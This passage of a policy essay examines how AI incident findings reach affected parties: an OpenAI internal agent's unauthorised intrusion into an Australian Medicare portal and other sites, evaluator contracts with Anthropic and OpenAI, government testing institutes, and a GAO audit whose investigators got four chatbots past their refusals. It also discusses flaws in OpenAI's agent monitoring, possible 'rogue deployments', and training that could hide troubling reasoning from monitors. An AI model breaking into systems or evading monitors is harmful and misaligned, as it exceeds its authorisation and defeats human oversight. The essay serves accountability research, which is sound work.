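On 24 September, Albanese told Australians that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). In November he was firmer, calling the incident minor in terms of privacy. Nobody has reported that individual patients were notified, and if the agent saw only aggregate figures, there were no specific patients to notify.

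The reassurance is probably correct, since the portal existed to publish statistics, but the public cannot check it. This time the government is also withholding material. A rapid review by several agencies, including the ASD and the Australian AI Safety Institute, produced 18 recommendations. The government published and accepted all of them on 10 November. It did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

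Australians learned in other ways how the two sides had handled the breach. Journalists obtained the September email. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled the documents on which Information Age based its timeline, because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for them. They include messages in which government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. So even a government with full access to a developer's findings may have its own reasons to share very little of them.

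### Did American agencies hear sooner?

Within days of Albanese's announcement, news broke that OpenAI's agents had also got into the websites of the US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and American universities. Albanese had not known of these cases when he spoke in New York, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. The article gives no date for OpenAI's notice to the American agencies, so it is unclear which government heard first or was told more.

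One American legislator's experience suggests that being in the developer's home country is not enough to get the logs. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, sent OpenAI questions about the incidents it had disclosed in July and asked for the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing him to its talk at the Black Hat conference. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. He was asking about different incidents, and a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer. An American committee can issue a subpoena and ask an American court to enforce it, which the Australian committee cannot do.

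In the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, the quickest notice in these accounts. Kwon attributed the speed to new real-time monitoring of models during tests. Angry headlines about the Medicare breach may also have led OpenAI to report sooner.

### Which levers Australia had

Australia's breach-notification law put no duty on OpenAI, because it applies to the organisation that holds the personal information. Any duty would have fallen on Services Australia, the victim, and only if the agent had reached personal data. The agency would then have had 30 days to assess the breach. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches in the required time, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

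Parliament can order people in Australia to give evidence and produce documents, but it cannot in practice force a chief executive to come from San Francisco. A summons to OpenAI's local staff might have worked, though they would not necessarily have had the agent's logs. Parliament received far more documentation from its own minister than from OpenAI.

A criminal investigation looked like the strongest means of obtaining evidence in September, when Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Police can obtain search warrants, and a treaty lets Australia and the United States ask each other to gather evidence for criminal cases. Such a request is the most obvious way to reach records held in California. But the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime,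 according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story that the aggregator compiled partly by machine from press reports. The obvious body to make that report was Services Australia, which is part of the government that was calling the breach unacceptable.

The government may have expected a case to fail. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says that nobody there meant the agent to break in. The November review recommended considering a new offence to fill this gap, covering developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. An investigation could still have been worth opening even if it never led to a charge, because it would have given Australia a formal way to ask for the logs. Without one, Australia could not use the treaty either.

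The remaining option was an informal request to the US government, and there is no public sign that Australia made one. The timing was bad, because President Trump had just used his own speech at the United Nations to attack calls to slow AI down. The US government had also criticised Australia's earlier rules for technology companies, including its social media ban for children under 16, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes.

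Procurement terms and other conditions of doing business in Australia get around the problem of jurisdiction because the government can withhold something the developer wants. An ordinary purchasing contract would not have helped, since it covers the product the government buys, and the intruder was an internal model under test. A broader clause could require any supplier whose systems enter an Australian network without permission to hand over the relevant logs within, say, two days. The government already plans something in this direction. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promise Australian standards for AI that build on what the government expects of companies opening data centres. But the government is also courting investment from the same American companies, and it can credibly threaten to turn them away only if it is willing to do so.

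### What the planned law would add

Developers currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. The government intends to introduce one in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose large penalties. Ministers had earlier hoped to have bills ready before the end of 2026. The length of the reporting period is still undecided.

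Bot Mutiny lists six obligations under consideration, including rapid notice of incidents to the Australian government and independent evaluation of models. These obligations would deal with the 30 days of silence, but none of them, as described, would entitle a hacked agency to the AI agent's logs or require the developer to notify a private victim such as a hospital.

The review also suggested protecting developers that report promptly, much as existing rules limit how Australian cyber agencies may use what companies voluntarily tell them. Such protection could well bring in more reports, including of near misses that nobody outside the developer would otherwise discover. But if it restricts sharing the reported material as well as using it against the developer, officials could hold the logs of an attack on a hospital and be unable to show them to the hospital.

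## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI and their right to publish

Evaluators who work with AI developers see material that neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government is known to have obtained, but their contracts restrict what they may disclose. In March 2026 Anthropic could still stop METR from publishing a review of Anthropic's safety claims. By October METR could publish without Anthropic's permission, though some other evaluators at the company could not. In November OpenAI signed its own agreements, with different terms. Affected parties are not covered by any of these contracts, so they learn only what the evaluators publish.

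### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It asked METR to criticise the argument and to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR's staff read the report with and without the redactions, saw some internal test data and asked Anthropic follow-up questions.

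METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's published reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR concluded that the redactions were fairly small, clearly marked and justified on balance. They mostly hid details of Anthropic's training methods, which competitors could plausibly have used.

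A few of the redactions did matter to METR's assessment. They concerned how far Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and included an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay secret, but it persuaded Anthropic to mention in the public version that METR had received the estimate. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence METR relied on, though not the number. METR also says that it could not check the estimate.

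METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down troubling reasoning. A model penalised for this might stop writing such reasoning down without behaving any better, and people who monitor its written reasoning would miss the problem. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

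This was probably an honest mistake, and a rule against lying would not have caught it. METR could tell readers about the exchange but could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It had planned to test those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before publication.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts all five, with minor objections. Anthropic had marked four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Other readers could not have raised these points because they see only the labels.

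Much of what METR learned was never in Anthropic's report. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic answered them privately. Some of the answers led METR to soften or drop criticisms, which it marks in the review as "resolved by private correspondence". The review doesn't always give the answer, so readers sometimes learn only that METR found it satisfactory. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave each of these answers out of its report, so METR's approval of the five redactions covers only part of what Anthropic kept private.

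Anthropic also checked METR's reviews before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026 Anthropic had a general veto but did not use it. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and was free to disclose that it had done so.

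METR could also say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. This safeguard against suppressing an audit takes little effort. Outsiders also learn that there is something to ask for, which the insurer in the earlier example needed to know.

The March review lists the criticisms METR withdrew after Anthropic revised its report, including two significant and six minor ones. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report and published both the original and updated reviews, each with an appendix on the differences. The appendices show what METR changed, though not necessarily everything Anthropic asked for. Readers of the Hugging Face investigation had no comparable record of the edits that followed OpenAI's comments.

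### The Frontier Risk Report

In those reviews METR criticised an argument that Anthropic had written. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents working inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, shared non-public information about how they use them, and answered a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge.

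METR wrote a private report for each company and a joint one for the public. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). A company could also leave the exercise without the public finding out.

These terms protected METR's ability to publish its conclusions better than its ability to publish the evidence for them. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. A reader who finds a claim thinly supported therefore cannot tell whether METR had little evidence or could not publish it.

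The right to leave silently makes it harder to interpret the list of participants. If a fifth company had taken part, read its private report and withdrawn, the public would have seen the same four names. There is no sign that this happened, and METR may have needed the concession to get four competitors to take part. But a company with alarming results has the most reason to leave, so the four may not be typical.

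### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

The two researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to give the public only a broad summary, which they published on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not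 independently disclose what it redacted.

The restriction on pointing out redactions does more harm than the redactions themselves. A reader who sees a marked gap can ask about it or discount the conclusion next to it. In this summary, a page with no marked gaps might mean that OpenAI removed nothing, or that the evaluators could not point out what it had removed. METR and Redwood did tell readers about the restriction, and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

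During the same weeks, METR and Redwood were also investigating the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. The same three organisations were involved in both projects, but METR and Redwood could tell readers whether redactions affected the conclusions only in the breach investigation. The monitoring review was a pilot, which may explain its stricter terms.

There is a good case for keeping most of the 61 pages private, since a detailed account of how to get past a monitoring system would help attackers. But attackers would gain nothing from knowing that OpenAI had removed, for example, two passages about test methods, so this does not explain why the evaluators could not say so. The case for privacy also weakens once OpenAI has fixed the flaws. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

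The summary was also late. Everyone outside the company received the same document at the same time, 72 days after the work ended. It described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, although OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. A business deciding in October how far to trust OpenAI's agents needed more recent information.

### Promises in September, negotiations in October

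In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment staff. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access like that of employees. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

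In a public letter, the evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. It does not specify how the evaluations should work, who chooses the evaluators or what they may publish, so a company could comply by commissioning a review and keeping all of it private.

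In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, the sources said, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

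Neither company denied the story outright. Anthropic said the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while new ones needed its approval until they had built a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Later the same month, METR and Redwood published the monitoring summary, with its ban on independently disclosing redactions. They had done that work in the summer, so OpenAI may have been describing a newer policy.

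Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside, whether or not anyone says so. METR has acknowledged that it weighed the risk of deterring developers when it drafted the Hugging Face report, which suggests that she is right. Even perfect publication clauses would not remove the pressure to avoid deterring developers.

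### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

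METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms, which are the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and much deeper access.

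SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Requiring approval before publication is easier to defend there than almost anywhere else, since a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has something to gain from leaving Anthropic satisfied. An agreed timetable for moving to a higher tier, or criteria that did not depend on the developer's opinion, would reduce this pressure.

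Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose or refuse its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR. But American bank inspectors generally keep their reports confidential, so METR has considerably more freedom to publish.

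Reuters reported that Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face about having it evaluate Anthropic's systems. This would give Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, some access to Anthropic, but would not help it obtain anything more from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The evaluators will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

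Apollo Research's terms are the most fully described. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

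Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. If an employee mentions that a team skipped a safety test before a launch, for example, Apollo can't report this as fact without confirmation, which is fair to OpenAI. But asking OpenAI for an attestation may reveal that somebody talked, and perhaps who, so the employee may prefer to say nothing.

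The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the dismissals may discourage others from talking, whether or not they were justified. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised much more.

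METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second assessment, of monitoring, does not yet have an agreed scope. METR could not report on incidents it had no access to, even if it were completely free to publish.

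Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. It cannot tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious omission, because an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal also ran on an internal model. Transluce will be unable to answer questions about such models from affected parties, who have good reason to ask.

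Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make the models safer, though it looks more like consulting than an audit.

Mowshowitz argues that the four agreements give evaluators much less access than an employee has. They are short pilots that restrict whom the evaluators can talk to and give no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, and none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still considers the projects worthwhile. Apollo's publication terms are clearly better than those of the monitoring review.

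| Arrangement | Who decides on publication | What the developer may remove | May the evaluator say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic, through a veto it did not use | Sensitive information | Yes |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Any non-public evidence | In general, but METR did not mark each omission |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | METR and Redwood, for a broad summary only | Sensitive information | Not independently |
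| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anthropic | Potentially anything, since it must approve the report | Unclear |
| Anthropic's middle tier | The evaluator | Sensitive information | Yes, and may dispute it |
| Anthropic's top tier | METR | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Yes, and may dispute it |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Apollo | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | Yes, with the effect on the conclusions |
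| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | The evaluator | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Yes, and should say if it matters |

### How far trade secrets justify control

The developers' main argument for controlling publication is that evaluators will learn trade secrets, and part of their worry is that someone will take a secret to a competitor. Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues add vetting, limits on taking material off site, and cooling-off periods before an evaluator may join a competitor.

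Evaluators take their own precautions, but these are not perfect. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few staff may see. According to its *Updates*, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The developers' concern is therefore reasonable, but the risk comes from laptops, people and networks. Approving the text of a report does not stop an evaluator's employee from taking a secret to a rival.

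A ban on working for two developers at once could also do harm if it covered whole organisations. METR would then have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could repeat the Frontier Risk Report, which drew on four companies. The ban seems sensible for individual employees.

A harder problem is that a published report may contain secrets, because the information needed to judge risk is sometimes information that a competitor would like to have. This happened in several of METR's reviews. The growth in computing power behind Opus 4 was commercially sensitive, but it also helped METR judge how capable the model might be. The criticism that METR reworded in March concerned changes in scale and training. METR's checklist also covered whether the model does an unusual amount of computation between one word and the next. If it did, its written reasoning might leave out much of what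 determines its behaviour, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would be less reliable. But the answer could reveal something about the model's architecture, which is one of the subjects Anthropic keeps off limits.

In the first two cases, METR could publish its judgement and withhold the sensitive details. Readers could not check part of the reasoning, but they learned what METR thought and how much it relied on private evidence. These cases are the best evidence that a narrow right to redact can work. Trade secrets may justify removing a figure or the description of a technique, but they rarely justify removing the conclusion, and it is hard to think of a case in which they would justify hiding the fact that something was removed.

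Charnock and colleagues base their proposal on a similar distinction. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, covering the scope of the assessment, the findings and supporting evidence, the limitations, and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions. It would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining the others.

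They acknowledge that longer reports give the two sides more to argue about, which could delay publication and make developers less willing to take part. The delay need not be long. METR submitted its March review to Anthropic for clearance on 4 March and published it eight days later. But if every report took as long as the summary of OpenAI's monitoring, most of a quarter would pass between the end of the work and publication. A fixed deadline for redactions, after which the evaluator could publish anyway, would make the quarterly schedule more credible.

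Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker option, an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings but still tell the public who carried out the assessment, when and for what purpose. This would be a poor general rule, since developers would be most likely to block the worst findings. But it would be better than letting a company withdraw silently, and it might persuade a reluctant developer to accept its first evaluator.

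The proposal's weak point is the meaning of "narrow". Amodei's September list included commercially sensitive information, and nearly any bad finding about a product is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's October examples are narrower, but the developer still decides first what falls into a category, and an evaluator who disagrees can do little except complain in public. Someone outside the contract needs to be able to read the disputed passage and decide. The arbitration that Brundage and colleagues suggested would provide this, but none of the published terms mentions anything like it.

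A victim might also want to obtain an evaluator's notes through a court. Charnock and colleagues see this as a drawback, because fear of compelled disclosure can make developers reluctant to share incident reports and board minutes. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle legal demands, including notifying the developer where the law permits, and they mention rules on how long evaluators keep their notes. For a hospital that an agent has attacked, those notes might be the only account of the incident that the developer did not write. Rules that required evaluators to delete them quickly would protect trade secrets but could leave the hospital without that account. It would be better to hold the notes in escrow with a neutral custodian, which Charnock and colleagues also list as an option.

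### Whether published evaluations change what companies do

Access to findings is more useful if publication leads companies to fix the problems found. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the most direct attempt to find out whether it does. For the paper, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the developers' own published standards.

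The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases led to binding action.

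Companies often fix flaws without announcing it, or announce a fix without crediting the person who found the flaw, so the 86% is not the share of problems they ignored. During METR's pilot, Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. That fix would apparently have failed the study's test if METR had reported it and Anthropic had not. The study also covers only published reports, so it cannot show whether companies respond more often to published findings than to private ones. Casper also co-wrote the embedded assessment proposal, so the two papers are not entirely independent support for formal rules.

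METR's reviews offer some evidence that the prospect of publication has an effect. An earlier version of its 2025 review contained six significant and 17 minor criticisms of Anthropic's report. The published version had three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. Anthropic knew that METR meant to publish whatever criticisms remained. Most of these improvements were to the report, though, which is easier to correct than the model itself.

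Even if most of the 154 findings led to quiet repairs, people outside the companies cannot tell which ones did. A bank that reads about a weakness in a model it uses does not know whether the weakness is still there. Casper and colleagues studied oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Under such procedures, someone would have tested the patches OpenAI said it had made to its monitoring system, and the people relying on the system could have seen the result.

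## Government testing institutes and unequal access between states

Governments also run their own evaluators, the best known of which are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can order a company to hand over a model, so they test what developers agree to show them. In September 2026, AISI found that even a developer's agreement may not be enough to get access, because another government can ask the developer to wait.

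### How the institutes get models and who sees the results

AISI opened in November 2023. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The US institute is therefore much smaller, although the US has most of the leading developers.

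Both institutes work under voluntary agreements with developers, and AISI has usually tested new models before their release. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign with both. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they would have let someone take over the computer the agent was working on and pose as the user on other websites, in an attack that worked about half the time. This account reflects well on OpenAI and CAISI, and a developer has less reason to publish one about a flaw that was left unfixed.

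AISI reports weaknesses to the developers, who try to fix them and tell AISI what they did. It also works with Britain's national security agencies and publishes research. In May 2024 it became the first government-backed body to release test results, which covered five models already on the market, according to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco*. AISI identified the models by colour instead of name. It can publish quickly. Its findings on Claude Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, whereas the public waited 72 days for the summary of OpenAI's monitoring.

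Some of what AISI learns in private reaches the public only in very general terms. On 30 November it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them. The letter drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Inc. Russia (2026), though many of the figures were the developers' own estimates. The letter also warned that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn late what those models can do. Pre-release testing easily misses internal models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

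Governments also withhold findings for their own reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by Humane Intelligence and NIST, the US standards agency that is CAISI's parent body. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. NIST never published the finished report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). A former employee said that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden.

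### Who could test the Mythos models

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get it for safety testing. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had similar institutes by then, but for independent results they had to rely largely on what AISI published. Anthropic may have turned some of them down, or they may never have asked. Some foreign ministry or regulator may also have used the model, but not tested it, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved organisations.

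In June the US government imposed export restrictions on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after finding a way around their safeguards. The restrictions covered all foreign nationals, even those working for American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew the models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission can legally demand access to models sold in the European Union, but that power is of little help when the US government forbids a company to export a model.

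Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, at first only to vetted American organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had not submitted the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until American agencies had finished their own review. The models were already out by then, so if the report is right, AISI lost the chance to test them before release.

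| Model | Date in 2026 | Testing by governments outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | AISI only |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Temporary US ban on use by any foreign national |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None at release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | AISI, before public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none until the US review was over |
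| Gemini 4 Argon | By 12 October | AISI |

Anthropic did not explain its decision on Mythos 5.1 at the time, saying only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times story, some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI but could not confirm it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later gave a US request as the reason.

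That is probably right, given the June restrictions and the later request. But AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the American reviewers had either finished with Astra before AISI tested it or made an exception for it. The official also gave the reason that "they're American companies", which explains why Washington could make the request but not what danger it was meant to prevent.

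The White House has declined to publish its framework for AI security, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Prominent organisations from the left and the right asked for it in a joint letter, arguing that unaccountable governance of such an important technology would probably lose the public's trust. There may be good reasons to keep parts of it secret, since a list of the attacks that American testers look for would show an adversary which ones they overlook. But that reason does not seem to apply to the order in which governments receive a model. If AISI knew that it would always receive models second, and how many days later, it could at least plan for the delay.

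### Britain's response

The British government was calm in public. Its spokesperson pointed to the Astra test, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. By his account, Anthropic treated all foreign organisations the same, but less favourably than American ones.

National security officials privately feared that AISI might stop getting the newest models altogether. In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* had already cited the American restrictions as a warning about relying on allies, and in August the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

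The White House reversed its request in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the press reports of the request and of its reversal. The wait for Mythos 5.1 has been longer and may not be over. When Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

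AISI still has no legal power to obtain models. A British law could stop developers from choosing to refuse access, but it could not resolve the conflict if the US government forbade them to provide it. AISI's usefulness to developers may protect its access better than a law would. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, work that developers would otherwise have to do or pay for. They also want AISI to rely less on early access by supporting British audit firms and researching ways to verify what developers and their agents do.

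British MPs have had less success getting findings than ministers had getting access to models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's October report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that these reasons for not publishing the passages did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

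Byrne is right about the distinction. Anthropic might still want to know how many people would read the report and where they would keep it, but those concerns justify setting conditions for handing it over, not refusing to do so. The government may also know more about the subject than the MPs who scrutinise it, since AISI had data from Anthropic for its letter to the prime minister.

### A government audit that needed no permission

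The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four chatbots without asking their developers for access. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly used the ordinary consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether they would help plan an attack. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests at first, but the investigators got usable information from each within 12 hours. GAO called the resulting plans largely viable.

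The GAO report, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, withholds the prompts and the methods for getting past the safeguards. It identifies the chatbots only as platforms A to D in its detailed findings. GAO presumably chose these redactions itself, because the developers had no contract with it and no veto. The report is therefore a better test of the argument for withholding findings on security grounds than most audits, in which a developer may also be protecting its reputation.

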